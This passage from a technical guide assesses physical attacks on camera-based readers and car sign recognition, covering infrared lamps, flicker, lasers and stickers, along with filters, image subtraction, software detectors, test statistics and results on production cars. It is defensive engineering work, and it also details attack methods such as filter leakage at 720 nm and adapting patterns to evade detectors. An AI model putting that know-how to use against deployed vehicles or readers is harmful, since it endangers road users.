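rows, where $t_{\mathrm{on}}$ is the length of the flash. With a delay of 30 microseconds, a flash of 0.1 ms and a bright band of 45 rows give the same 1.25 ms.

The main sweep then varies the flicker frequency and depth while the reader reads real ballots, labels, faces or signs as usual. It can start at 90 Hz, around the upper limit of what people see. For sinusoidal flicker, the stripe contrast cannot exceed $1/(\pi f t_{\mathrm{exp}})$ times the flicker depth, so if the shortest exposure is 1 ms there is little reason to go above about 6,000 Hz. The frequencies should be unevenly spaced, because with a 1 ms exposure, a test at only 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz would find no stripes and the reader would seem immune. Testing each frequency at depths of 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent shows how much ambient light is needed to protect the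 reader. A fast light sensor at the object's surface has to confirm the depth, because the lamp's settings do not account for ambient light.

The sweep should include frequencies that keep the stripes still and others that make them roll. The assessor should pay particular attention to intermediate light levels, because cameras use longer exposures in dim light and very bright light overwhelms the light from the lamp. For cameras that merge exposures, the assessor also tests short pulses, aimed at the scene and towards the lens, and notes any switch to night mode.

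Every run needs two comparisons, one with steady light of the same average brightness and colour, and one with the lamp off. A reader that fails under the steady light has a problem with brightness or glare. The assessor keeps the same records as in the infrared tests. Stripes that appear in the image without changing the reader's answer count as a warning, because a plain sweep does not look for the worst pattern. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a model that designed stripes fooled in most frames would have passed a test with random stripes. If the sweep finds strong stripes, the assessor simulates designed patterns on the reader's own model, using the measured row delay and exposure, and confirms the worst ones with a real lamp.

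Flicker below about 60 Hz can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so nobody should be present for flicker this slow without a medical safety check. *SEOYUN* notes that even at faster rates, the frequency guidance in IEEE 1789-2015, which covers the health risks of flickering light, does not guarantee comfort.

### Remedies and their costs

A longer exposure is the easiest remedy, because it often needs only a change of settings. In laboratory tests by Guo and colleagues, the attacker could no longer produce a chosen label at any distance once the exposure reached 1/250 second. The stripe formula helps explain why. To fit a full cycle onto a sign 100 rows tall, the lamp has to flicker at 333 Hz or more, and at those frequencies a 1/250 second exposure preserves at most about a fifth of a sinusoidal flicker's depth. A slower flicker keeps more contrast but produces only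 a broad change in brightness.

A longer exposure increases motion blur. A parcel moving at 2 metres a second travels 1 millimetre during a 0.5 ms exposure and 8 millimetres during a 4 ms exposure, which is enough to ruin a fine barcode. In bright light, the longer exposure also needs a smaller aperture or a grey filter to prevent overexposure, and a fixed grey filter makes the reader worse at night. Where the owner controls the lighting, brighter steady lamps reduce the flicker depth without adding blur, provided the camera does not shorten its exposure in response, which would make the stripes sharper again.

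Varying the exposure slightly from frame to frame gives little protection, even though the attacker has to plan for a particular value. Signals that Guo and colleagues designed for one short exposure kept working across a wide range of others, as long as the exposure stayed below about 1/500 second. Merging the varied exposures into one picture can also create the weakness that Domeke and colleagues exploited. They suggest rejecting any exposure that is inconsistent with the others before merging. In a night-time simulation with three exposures, their method found the corrupted one in all 756 cases without rejecting a clean one, and cut the typical brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that it works inside a commercial camera.

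A global shutter removes the stripes because it exposes every row during the same part of the flicker cycle, but flicker can still affect whole frames. If the exposure is short, a frame can come out bright or dark depending on when the exposure begins, and a projector that alternates pictures can still put an unwanted one into a single frame. Köhler and colleagues note that a laser aimed at such a camera can still blind it. Global-shutter sensors also need extra memory on the chip and cost more, and replacing cameras already in use costs more still. Guo and colleagues mention sensors that read their rows in random order, which would scatter a designed pattern, but these would also require new hardware.

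Comparing each frame with the one before takes little computation but misses many attacks. With a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, Köhler and colleagues detected every attempt to blind the camera but only 6.55 per cent of one set of stripe attacks, because ordinary traffic scenes change about as much between frames as scenes under those attacks. Stationary stripes are even harder to detect this way, because only the first affected frame differs from the one before.

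A better comparison changes the camera's exposure time between frames. Painted stripes look the same at two exposures once the software has corrected the brightness, but stripes from a 1,000 Hz lamp go from strong at 0.25 ms to absent at 1 ms. Using three different exposures would leave fewer frequencies at which the stripes look the same in every frame. At 30 frames a second, three frames take a tenth of a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time. The software therefore has to align the pictures before comparing them, and the reader produces its result later.

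Köhler and colleagues also trained a small add-on to existing detectors that recognises stripes in a single frame. It was right in 98.8 to 99.6 per cent of 3,560 test frames and added almost no computing time. One version raised 11 false alarms. At 30 frames a second, that rate would produce one at least every 11 seconds, so a system would have to wait for several suspicious frames before acting. The test stripes came from the same camera as the training stripes, so a buyer should ask for results on the reader's own camera and on light patterns new to the detector.

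## Choosing a filter, a second sensor or a software check

If a reader is meant for visible light, the designer can block near-infrared with an infrared-cut filter. A night-time number-plate camera would stop working behind that filter, so it needs other protection. Vehicle and security cameras are the hardest to protect, because many read colours by day and need the extra infrared light after dark.

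### Blocking near-infrared

In the test by Kühr and colleagues mentioned earlier, adding a filter in front of the same type of sensor cut two classifiers' error rates from 100 per cent to zero, whether the display showed two sectors or a full disc. With the filter, the classifiers' average confidence in the correct sign was about 93 per cent. In a separate test on a stop sign, with no filter and the display's LEDs off, they averaged 98 and 71 per cent. The filter stopped the attack without an obvious loss of confidence, although the lighting in the two tests may have differed.

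The test used one display at 860 nm, and a stronger source could still get through a weak filter. The designer should use the strongest assumed source to calculate the rejection needed, as described earlier, and confirm it on the installed reader.

An infrared-cut filter also does nothing against visible attacks such as flicker or glowing fluorescent ink. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to shine visible patterns into a camera's lens. Some of the light bounced between the glass surfaces and formed faint extra images, called ghosts, which they positioned over a road sign. At dusk, in 4,000 lux, 51 per cent of attempts made the classifier give the sign the label they had chosen. At noon, in 40,000 lux, none succeeded. A lens hood reduces ghosts but narrows the camera's view.

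### Do filters already solve the problem?

Man et al. left infrared out of their study because filters easily remove it from visible-light systems. Sato et al. and Zimmer et al. studied infrared attacks because they believe many vehicle cameras have no such filter.

Both views can be right. The filter test supports the claim that filters work, but it doesn't measure how many vehicles have them, and the public evidence on that is thin. Sato and colleagues say that manufacturers seldom disclose this. The one car they name as lacking filters is the Tesla Model 3, based on the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues. Zimmer and colleagues cite the same study for the much broader claim that filters are often missing from most modern vehicles. They also mention infrared-sensitive systems from Mobileye and Mercedes, patents for such cameras, and one camera module sold without a filter. These examples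 show that unfiltered vehicle cameras exist, but they don't show what share of cars on the road have them.

An assessor does not need to settle this question. The LED check described earlier shows within minutes whether the installed camera records near-infrared.

### What a filter costs in low light

In an appendix, Zimmer and colleagues argue that fitting filters is not feasible. They say filters would make cameras much worse at night, block the infrared that helps vehicles detect lane markings, and add considerable cost. The other two sign studies also mention the low-light problem. The objection is plausible, but none of the three studies measured how much recognition suffers.

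The filter removes only the near-infrared part of the camera's signal, so its effect can be roughly estimated. The table uses the invented shares from the earlier example of ink under different lamps. The estimate assumes that most of the noise is shot noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square root of the signal.

| Light source | Near-infrared share of the signal | Signal left behind the filter | Signal-to-noise ratio left | Exposure needed to recover the signal |
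|---|---|---|---|---|
| White LED | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 times |
| Daylight | 25% | 75% | 87% | 1.3 times |
| Tungsten lamp | 60% | 40% | 63% | 2.5 times |
| 850 nm lamp | 100% | 0% | 0% | No exposure is long enough |

A real filter also blocks a few per cent of visible light. In very dark scenes, the sensor's electronic noise matters more, and the signal-to-noise ratio under the tungsten lamp could fall to 40 per cent.

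The amount of useful light a filter removes therefore depends mainly on the lighting. It removes very little where street lamps and headlights are white LEDs, but all of it if the camera depends on its own 850 nm lamp.

To measure how much a filter reduces a reader's low-light performance, the assessor can test the reader with and without the filter on ordinary objects, down to the darkest conditions in which it has to work. Both tests should use the longest exposure that motion blur allows. If the reader stays within its permitted error rate down to 2 lux without the filter but only down to 5 lux with it, it needs 2.5 times as much visible light when filtered. The assessor also has to record the type of lamp, because a lux meter doesn't measure infrared.

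Zimmer and colleagues note that Tesla sold more than 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023. If each car has eight cameras and each filter costs 2 dollars, filters for a year's sales would cost about 10 million dollars, or 16 dollars per car. That cost is a weak reason to leave filters out of a new design.

Adding filters to cars already on the road would cost much more. A glass filter 0.5 mm thick, placed between the lens and the sensor, moves the point of focus back by about 0.17 mm, so a technician would have to open the camera, refocus it and recalibrate it. A filter in front of the lens avoids refocusing but receives light at steeper angles, at which some coatings let through light they should block.

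Zimmer and colleagues also tried protecting the sign instead of the camera, with films that absorb infrared. The films made the sign considerably harder to recognise in natural light.

### Switchable filters, second cameras and newer sensors

A switchable filter gives good colour by day and lets in more light at night, but it leaves the camera exposed in low light, when infrared attacks on signs work best. An attacker might also be able to trigger the switch, because pulsed light made one home security camera turn on its spotlight or infrared mode.

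With two cameras, a filtered one can read signs at all hours while an unfiltered one looks for people and lane markings in the dark. This answers much of the low-light objection, which concerns lane markings and the wider scene, whereas the attacks target sign reading. Road signs are also relatively easy to read at night because they reflect headlights back towards the car. The headlight rules that Zimmer and colleagues cite allow up to about 22 lux on a sign 9 metres away, but designers would need to test whether this is enough for the filtered camera.

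The second camera adds another sensor and lens, more computing and a calibration that has to stay accurate for years. The unfiltered camera can also still be attacked in the tasks it handles. For example, infrared-absorbing tape could hide a pedestrian from it.

Zimmer and colleagues mention newer day-and-night sensors, including a design based on a perovskite crystal. These could give colours similar to those of a filtered camera by day while still recording infrared at night. Better colour doesn't show how well the sensor rejects a strong infrared source. At night, the sensor is meant to record infrared, so the same attacks could still work. The buyer should scan the sensor's response both by day and at night.

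Man and colleagues suggest checking signs against their known locations, or adding radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An attack would then have to work against several sources at once. However, maps can be out of date, especially at roadworks, and neither radar nor lidar can easily confirm the number printed on a speed-limit sign. Man and colleagues also consider attacks on lidar much easier than their own camera attack, because an attacker can send false pulses straight into the sensor.

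### Protecting readers that need near-infrared

A reader with an 850 nm lamp can use a band-pass filter that admits only light near that wavelength, for example from 830 to 870 nm. The filter blocks visible light, most sunlight, and light from attack lamps at 780 or 940 nm. It does not block light from an attacker's 850 nm lamp, and 850 nm lamps are common.

The reader can also take one image with its lamp on and one with it off, then subtract them. If $S$ is the surface's reflectance, $L$ the light from the reader's lamp and $A$ all other light, the result is

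$$(L+A)\,S - A\,S = L\,S$$

Suppose the reader's lamp gives every part of a white label a value of 100, and an attacker's lamp adds 60 to one patch. The patch then has a value of 160 with the reader's lamp on and 60 with it off. The difference is 100, the same as on the rest of the label, so the attacker's pattern disappears.

Subtraction does not remove the effect of infrared-absorbing ink or tape, because these change $S$. It also fails if the patch is overexposed or the object moves between the images. An attacker could flash a lamp in sync with the reader's lamp, so the reader should take the lit and unlit images in an unpredictable order.

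### Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered image

Two images of the same object, one taken through an infrared-cut filter and one without, can expose an infrared pattern. If $U$ is a pixel value in the unfiltered image, $V$ the value at the same place in the filtered image, and $g$ a correction for different exposures, the software calculates

$$D = U - g\,V$$

In the earlier simulated example, an infrared lamp raised the red value of a sign's white background from 180 to 252. The filtered camera would still record 180. With equal exposures, $D$ is 72 where the lamp shines and close to zero elsewhere, so the attacker's pattern stands out.

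In daylight, $D$ is rarely zero even without an attack, because sunlight contains infrared and different materials reflect different amounts of it. A letter printed in dye-based black ink may be dark in one image and nearly invisible in the other, so a simple threshold on $D$ would flag many ordinary objects. The software should look for shapes in $D$ that have no counterpart in the filtered image, such as a disc in the middle of a plain background. The designer needs pictures of ordinary objects under every kind of light on the site to set the limits.

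The images also have to line up. If two cameras sit a distance $b$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object at distance $Z$ appears in slightly different places in their images. The shift is

$$p = \frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

With a focal length of 1,200 pixels and cameras 5 centimetres apart, the shift is 12 pixels at 5 metres, 6 at 10 metres and 3 at 20 metres. If the software corrects for an object at 10 metres, the images are still misaligned by 6 pixels at 5 metres and by 3 pixels at 20 metres. Such an error produces a false difference of 160 along the edge of a black digit with a pixel value of 20 on a white background of 180, more than twice the difference caused by the infrared lamp in the example.

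Timing errors have a similar effect. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres in 1/30 second, which shifts the image of a sign 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side by about 12 pixels. A timing error of 1 millisecond shifts it by only about a third of a pixel. Flickering street lamps can also create false differences if the two exposures start at different times or have different lengths.

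The designer can reduce these errors by triggering the cameras at the same time and aligning the images on the outline of the sign. The software can also ignore a narrow strip around every edge, but an attacker who knows this could place a pattern along the edges of the letters.

Some cameras avoid most of the alignment problem by putting infrared pixels beside the colour pixels on one sensor, or by splitting the light behind a single lens. These designs lose some resolution or light. The comparison is much easier for a page reader, which can photograph a still page under one lamp and then another.

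The software can run a recognition model on each image, instead of comparing pixels, and raise an alarm when the answers differ. This tolerates small shifts between the images, but an ordinary misreading in either run can cause a false alarm. If each run independently misreads 1 per cent of ordinary images, the two answers will disagree on about 2 per cent of them.

Both comparisons are more useful for detecting attacks than for reading safely in the dark, because neither helps much when the filtered image is too dark to read. If that image is bright enough, the optical reader can take its answer from it and use the other image to detect an attempted attack.

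### Software checks and their error rates

Software checks are attractive because they need no new optics. The table gives their published results, but these come from different images and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Check | Attack it assumes | Result under attack | Effect on ordinary images | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour around overexposed areas | Bright infrared display that the camera records as magenta | Detected in 55 to 99% of images | 2 false alarms in about 27,000 | No |
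| Counting shapes | Infrared pattern with many small pieces | Attack success of 2.05% with a still camera, 25.3% from a moving car | No false alarms in 54 still images, about 16 in 476 moving ones | No |
| Laser speckle | Laser spot on a sign | Detected in 96% of images by day, 92% at night | False alarms in 2.7% by day, 6.7% at night | No |
| Smoothing the image | Changes that are small compared with the object's features | Attack success fell from 95.16% to 61.77 or 67.72% | Misread images rose from 1.2% to 3.4 or 4.7% | Not stated |
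| Adversarial training | Attacks similar to the training examples | Attack success fell from 95.16% to 62.89% | Misread images rose from 1.2% to 1.3% | Not stated |
| Consistency over frames | Wrong labels that change from frame to frame | Argued about, not measured | Not measured | No |

The colour check by Kühr and colleagues finds areas where red, green and blue are all close to their maximum, then counts the brightest pixels of each colour in and around each area. On their sensor, infrared light produces more of these pixels in red and blue than in green, and the software raises an alarm when it finds this imbalance. Detection was best with a stop sign at night and worst with a 20-centimetre display in front of a speed-limit sign.

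The false-alarm rate is impressive, but it was measured on a narrow range of scenes. The 27,000 images are equivalent to 15 minutes of video at 30 frames a second, and they showed the same few signs with the display switched off. Advertising lights, brake lights or a low sun might cause more false alarms. The check also has to suit the sensor, because some cameras record infrared as orange. An attacker could try dimming the display until no area is overexposed, so that the software never starts its colour count. It is unknown whether the dimmer display would still cause misreadings.

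Zimmer and colleagues used the Segment Anything model to divide each picture into shapes. Their patterned lamp adds many shapes to a sign, so a high count suggests an attack. They set the alarm threshold at 22 shapes for still images and 9 for images from a moving car. These thresholds appear to come from the same images used to measure performance, which makes the results look better than they would on new signs. A car would also need a rule for changing the threshold as it approaches a sign.

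The overall scores understate the importance of the false alarms. There were 16 in 476 ordinary images, or 3.4 per cent, which is about one a second at 30 frames a second while a sign is in view. The still-image test had no false alarms, but it used only 54 ordinary images, so the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

Counting shapes would probably miss a laser spot or a plain disc, since each adds only one or two shapes. The patterned attack might also work with fewer squares. In simulation at 2,000 lux, Zimmer and colleagues still made the classifier give some wrong label in about 90 per cent of cases with 32 squares instead of 192. To force a particular label at a similar rate, they needed about 96 squares on the easier task of changing one speed limit into another.

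To detect laser spots, Sato and colleagues first select the parts of the sign that show the false colours infrared produces in their camera. They then look for rapid changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which are typical of speckle. If more than 1 per cent of the selected region shows such changes, the software raises an alarm. The daytime and night-time tests each used only 75 ordinary and 75 attacked images. The five false alarms among the 75 ordinary images at night are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 15 per cent. The paper's introduction reports 96 per cent detection and 6.7 per cent false alarms together, but the first figure comes from the daytime test and the second from the night-time one.

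An attacker can avoid this check by using an LED lamp, whose light does not produce strong speckle, as Zimmer and colleagues note about their own attack. Low image resolution may also blur the speckle from a laser.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings, which can remove isolated changes. It is less suitable for infrared patterns that cover much of a sign, because smoothing strong enough to erase them may also erase the digits. Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. This training barely affected accuracy on ordinary signs, but the attack still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time. Both tests used simulated attacks at 10 lux, so their results cannot be compared directly with those for shape counting in real photographs.

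### Why masking fails on traffic signs

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a specified kind can change a model's answer. *PatchCleanser* masks different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. If one of the masks completely covers the attacker's patch, the model should give the correct answer.

The guarantee assumes that the model can still recognise a partly covered object, which is often true of a dog or a chair. But on a speed-limit sign, covering part of the 3 can make 35 look like 85, and covering the whole digit leaves no way to tell what the speed limit was.

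Sato and colleagues tested the method on simulated laser spots. It reduced average accuracy from 95 to 82 per cent on ordinary signs and from 29 to 4 per cent on attacked ones. It also certified wrong answers for 13 per cent of ordinary images and 54 per cent of attacked ones. In one case, the classifier read every attacked stop sign correctly without the method and none with it.

These spots were slightly larger than the patch size assumed in the test, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them. But the errors on ordinary signs show that the masking itself is the larger problem. The patterned lamp's squares can also spread across the whole sign, leaving no unaffected part for the model to use.

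### Consistency over several frames

A driving system can compare its sign readings over several frames and flag a stop sign that is briefly read as a speed limit. Zimmer and colleagues argue that this would not stop their attack. In their best driving test, the wrong label they had chosen appeared in all but one frame, so there was almost no change to detect. They did not run any of the published consistency checks on their videos.

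Their argument is strongest for that test. In other drives, the attack failed in 15 to 20 per cent of frames, which would give a consistency check more disagreement between frames to detect. The label can also change with distance. When Kühr and colleagues used two sectors in front of a stop sign, one model's most frequent output was "no vehicles" at 15 and 20 metres and "keep right" at 5 and 10 metres. A check could detect the change, but only when the car was already close.

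Taking the most common answer across several frames can increase errors if the model misreads most of them. If a model independently misreads 30 per cent of frames in the same way, a majority of five frames is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If it misreads 80 per cent, the majority is wrong 94 per cent of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so their errors are not independent, and when errors are rare, voting helps less than this calculation suggests.

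### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about a software check can design the pattern to avoid it. Man and colleagues note that an attacker can add some defences to the search as constraints. For a check that gives each image a suspicion score, the attacker would look for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) + c\,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

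where $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the wrong answer, $s$ is the suspicion score, $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, and $c$ sets how strongly the search avoids an alarm. For shape counting, $s$ would be the number of shapes. The search would then favour patterns that fool the model with fewer pieces.

Sato and colleagues reject existing methods that look for unusual patterns because these are generally vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Their own speckle detector also looks for unusual patterns, and they did not test it against an attacker who adapts. The same criticism applies to the colour check and the shape count. Their detection rates apply only to attackers who do not know about the check or do not try to avoid it.

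In a laser experiment on stop signs, Sato and colleagues optimised spots for one detector, then tested them on another. Spots designed for Faster R-CNN worked on YOLOv3 in only 20 per cent of trials, but those designed for YOLOv3 worked on both detectors every time. Someone who tested only the first kind might conclude that running both models gives good protection, although an attacker who started with YOLOv3 could fool both.

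The assessor should therefore give the testers the software, its threshold and enough time to search for a way round it. A trial counts as a successful attack if the reader gives a wrong answer and raises no alarm. The assessor should report the share of trials that succeed alongside the false-alarm rate on ordinary objects, because a lower threshold may catch more attacks but also interrupt normal use more often.

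Attackers can adapt to filters too, by using more power, a wavelength that leaks through, or visible light. But the designer can measure the leak and calculate how much extra power an attacker needs, and people are more likely to notice visible light. The designer can't make a similar calculation for the software checks, so a filter is the better first choice wherever the reader can work with one.

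### Choosing by type of reader

The table assumes that the designer has measured the reader's response and tested the chosen defence under the darkest working conditions.

| Reader | Suggested defence | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light scanner or barcode reader | Fixed infrared-cut filter | Usually small, but higher if someone has to refocus an existing camera | Visible patterns, flicker, and infrared sources strong enough to leak through |
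| Passport or document reader that uses infrared | Visible and infrared images of the same still page, with a comparison of the text | Extra lamp and longer reading time | Forgeries that match in both images |
| Vehicle camera that reads signs | Filtered camera for signs and, if needed, an unfiltered one for other tasks | Second camera, computing and calibration | Visible attacks, poor visibility in the dark, and infrared attacks on the unfiltered camera's tasks |
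| Day-and-night security camera | Switchable filter by day, and the camera's own lamp with lamp-off subtraction at night | Moving parts, fewer usable frames and errors when people move | Infrared-absorbing tape, and lamps that flash in step with the camera |
| Number-plate or face reader with an infrared lamp | Band-pass filter and lamp-off subtraction, with a visible-light image for checking | Extra camera or images, and too little visible light at night | Inks, covers and masks that look normal in both images |
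| Installed camera that the owner cannot modify | Software checks tested on that camera, with another source of information for important decisions | False alarms, computing and human review | Attackers who adapt, and attacks the software was not designed to detect |

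## Writing the input specification and judging the remaining risk

After choosing the defences, the designer writes an input specification that records the limits on the light the reader can accept, the evidence for those limits, and who has accepted the risk from light outside them. An operator can use it to check whether the tests still cover the reader after someone installs new street lamps or replaces a windscreen.

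### A worked example

The table is an example for an invented car camera that reads traffic signs. All its values are made up.

| Entry | Example value |
|---|---|
| Unit tested | Camera behind its own windscreen, firmware 2.1; 3 units scanned in full, 29 checked with LEDs |
| Task | Read stop and speed-limit signs from 40 to 10 metres away, at up to 50 km/h |
| Intended band | 420 to 680 nm |
| Response outside the band | Scanned from 350 to 1,100 nm, at the image centre and in a corner; worst values in the next table |
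| Day mode | Above 80 lux; exposure 0.1 to 2 ms |
| Night mode | Below 50 lux; exposure 2 to 10 ms; the infrared-cut filter stays in place |
| Row timing | Rolling shutter, 1,080 rows, 20 microseconds apart in both modes |
| Light sources tested | Sun, white LED street lamps, tungsten and LED headlights; LEDs at 780, 850 and 940 nm, up to 3 watts per square metre at the sign; white LED flickering at 90 to 20,000 Hz |
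| Ordinary signs | No wrong final reading in 300 approaches by day and 59 at night |
| Signs under infrared patterns | No wrong final reading in 30 night approaches at each wavelength |
| Not tested | Light from 700 to 770 nm, lasers, fluorescent ink, fog, less than 2 lux |

Between 50 and 80 lux, this camera stays in its current mode, so the tester has to cover that range in both modes. Day and night need separate entries even when the filter is fixed, because exposure and the surrounding light change. For the switchable surveillance cameras Niu and colleagues describe, a single rejection figure would be wrong for part of every day.

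The response figures become useful when the designer combines them with an assumed attack. Suppose a lamp delivers 3 watts per square metre to part of a sign, about the most that the outdoor laser tests used. Headlights giving 20 lux deliver roughly 0.08 watts of visible light per square metre, and an overcast day at 5,000 lux delivers about 20. If the sign reflects all this light equally well and visible light counts as 550 nm, the lamp's signal relative to the normal signal from a white background is

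$$\ell = \frac{s(\lambda)}{s(550)} \times \frac{E_{\text{lamp}}\,\lambda}{E_{\text{visible}} \times 550}$$

where $s$ is the camera's response per photon and $E$ is power per area.

| Lamp | Response relative to green | Added signal at 5,000 lux | Added signal at 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 nm | 1/20 | 1% | 250% |
| 780 nm | 1/1,000 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 850 nm | 1/3,000 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 940 nm, image corner | 1/2,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

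The filter works well at the three wavelengths in the recognition tests. But at 720 nm, on the filter's sloping edge, the lamp would make a white patch about three and a half times as bright to the camera at night. The same lamp adds only about 2 lux of visible light to the 20 from the headlights, so a driver might see a faint red tint or nothing.

The designer could fit a filter that cuts off at a shorter wavelength, but it would also weaken the red of stop signs and speed-limit borders. Another option is to test recognition with a 720 nm lamp. Until someone runs that test, the car should not change its speed at night based on this camera alone.

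The specification also needs a list of events that require a retest.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New sensor, lens, filter or windscreen | Response check, then recognition |
| Firmware that alters exposure, colour or mode switching | Exposure, row timing, mode switching and recognition |
| Retrained recognition model | Recognition, with patterns optimised against the new model |
| New lamps along the route | Recognition under those lamps, including flicker |
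| A published attack that uses untested light | Recognition under that light |

### How much a small test can show

Ten successes in ten trials look conclusive, but an attack that works only 80 per cent of the time would produce such a run about once in nine tests. To find how low the true rate could plausibly be, the assessor looks for the rate at which $n$ successes in a row would have a 5 per cent chance. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure:

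$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad q_{\text{high}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

These are one-sided limits at 95 per cent confidence.

| Independent trials, all with the same result | True rate of that result is at least | True rate of the opposite result is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

The invented camera's record of no failures therefore supports an error rate below about 1 per cent by day but only below 5 per cent at night. A single failure in the 300 daytime approaches would raise the daytime limit to about 1.6 per cent. The assessor has to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who restarts the test after each failure will eventually get a run with no failures by luck.

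The limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. They also assume that failures occur at random, whereas an attacker looks for the pattern and position most likely to cause one. Thirty approaches without a failure put an upper limit on the success rate of the infrared pattern tested, but a different pattern might work every time.

Frames from one video are not independent trials. In the five car-park drives by Kühr and colleagues, ResNet-50 misread 29, 54, 64, 48 and 28 per cent of frames, an average of 45 per cent. Treating each drive as one measurement gives a 95 per cent range of about 25 to 64 per cent for the long-run average. If each drive had 100 frames and an assessor treated all 500 as independent, the range would be 40 to 49 per cent, which is far too narrow. With this much variation between drives, 100 frames from one drive give about as much information as ten independent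 frames.

### Tests on production cars

Most of the attacks described so far targeted research models running on computers separate from the car. Tests on complete cars are rarer, and most of those described here used printed signs or stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

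A larger test gave a more reassuring result. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. The team put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to hide them from the cars. They made the stickers by reproducing three published attacks, using two research models for each. They drove at 5 mph on a sunny car-park roof, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux.

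The researchers tested 30 combinations of sticker design, car and sign, three times each. The attack failed every time in 28 of them. In the other two, both with the same car, it hid a stop sign every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for attacks moved from one model to another.

None of the stickers used infrared, so the study provides no evidence about how these cars respond to it. Each combination was also tested only three times. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed such uniform results, but three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent for that combination. They stopped at three because the tests already took more than two hours per car and the light would have changed during a longer session.

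The estimate that these results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too high. It includes every car sold by five brands, but the tests covered one model from each of four. Different models from one brand may use different cameras and software.

Infrared tests on a production car go back to 2021. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *I Can See the Light*, put infrared LEDs in a small model traffic light and showed it to a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a red light, and with a 30-watt source it also displayed a stop line. It detected the false light from at most about 10 metres, and not at all when the source was below 15 watts. In another experiment, a drone carrying 850 nm LEDs made the car display vehicles and a pedestrian that were not there.

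These experiments show that infrared can affect a production car's own recognition system, but they involved traffic lights and false objects. Later studies by Sato et al., Zimmer et al. and Kühr et al. used infrared against signs, but none tested a production car's own sign reader.

### From a wrong frame to an accident

A car may combine many frames into one reading of a sign, and some cars keep that reading after the sign disappears. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

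This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability each time succeeds all five times in only 59 per cent of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign with 20 per cent probability each time succeeds at least once in 67 per cent of approaches.

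The researchers made a similar calculation from outdoor measurements of printed attacks on research models. One sticker design hid a stop sign in 57 per cent of frames on average, but the estimated chance of hiding it from a car with memory was below 7 per cent. But memory cannot fully explain their results on real cars, because every attack failed on the car without memory and both successful attacks were on a car that had it.

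The memory test did not cover attacks that change a sign's label. In the infrared tests, many models misread a sign at 15 or 20 metres and read it correctly at 5. A car that keeps its first reading would store the wrong label, but one that updates its reading as it gets closer would recover. The assessor has to find out which rule the installed system follows.

An up-to-date map can expose some errors, but Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car will still brake if it reads a speed limit of 20 km/h where its map gives 80. That is plausible for a cautious system, but they did not test it. If they are right, a map protects better against a false high limit than against a false low one, which is also dangerous because it can cause sudden braking on a fast road.

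Extra cameras help mainly against light aimed at a single lens. To create false objects, Wang, Yao and colleagues first had to blind two of the Tesla's three forward cameras. The car warned its driver only when all three were blinded. Light from a pattern on a sign reaches every camera that has the sign in view, so three cameras with similar filters may all record the pattern.

The next step depends on what the car does with the reading. In cars that only display the speed limit, a wrong number does harm only if the driver follows it. All three cars in the NDSS study that read speed limits showed the new limit only after passing the sign, when the driver could no longer easily check it against the sign. The study measured success by the display, so it did not test whether a hidden sign changed the car's speed.

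A driver who sees the real sign can still correct the car if there is enough time. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 35 metres to stop. A driver who realises only 20 metres from the line that the car is not stopping for a stop sign cannot stop before the line.

Drivers may also notice the attacker's lamp. Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 100 men and 100 women, and seven of them could see infrared light above 780 nm, but none could see it above 900 nm. The paper gives no brightness or viewing distance for the survey, so the result does not apply directly to a lamp beside a road. If it did, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 100 passing drivers could see the lamp, though that driver might not recognise it as an attack.

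### Which production cars lack a filter?

The claim that the Tesla Model 3 has no infrared-cut filters is based on the 2021 tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, who did not report a response curve for its cameras. The car's reaction to infrared doesn't prove that a filter is missing, since light from a strong lamp can pass through a weak filter.

The paper does give another reason to expect a strong infrared response. It reports that the car's front and side cameras have clear pixels in place of the usual green ones, to collect more light at night. Clear pixels also let near-infrared through, unless a separate filter blocks it.

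The paper argues against fitting filters because each would cost 100 to 150 dollars, on a camera that costs about 1,000 dollars. For six cameras, that is 600 to 900 dollars per car. The earlier estimate of 16 dollars per car assumed 2 dollars per filter. The higher figure may be the price for single parts rather than large orders, and only a supplier's quotation for the real volume would confirm this.

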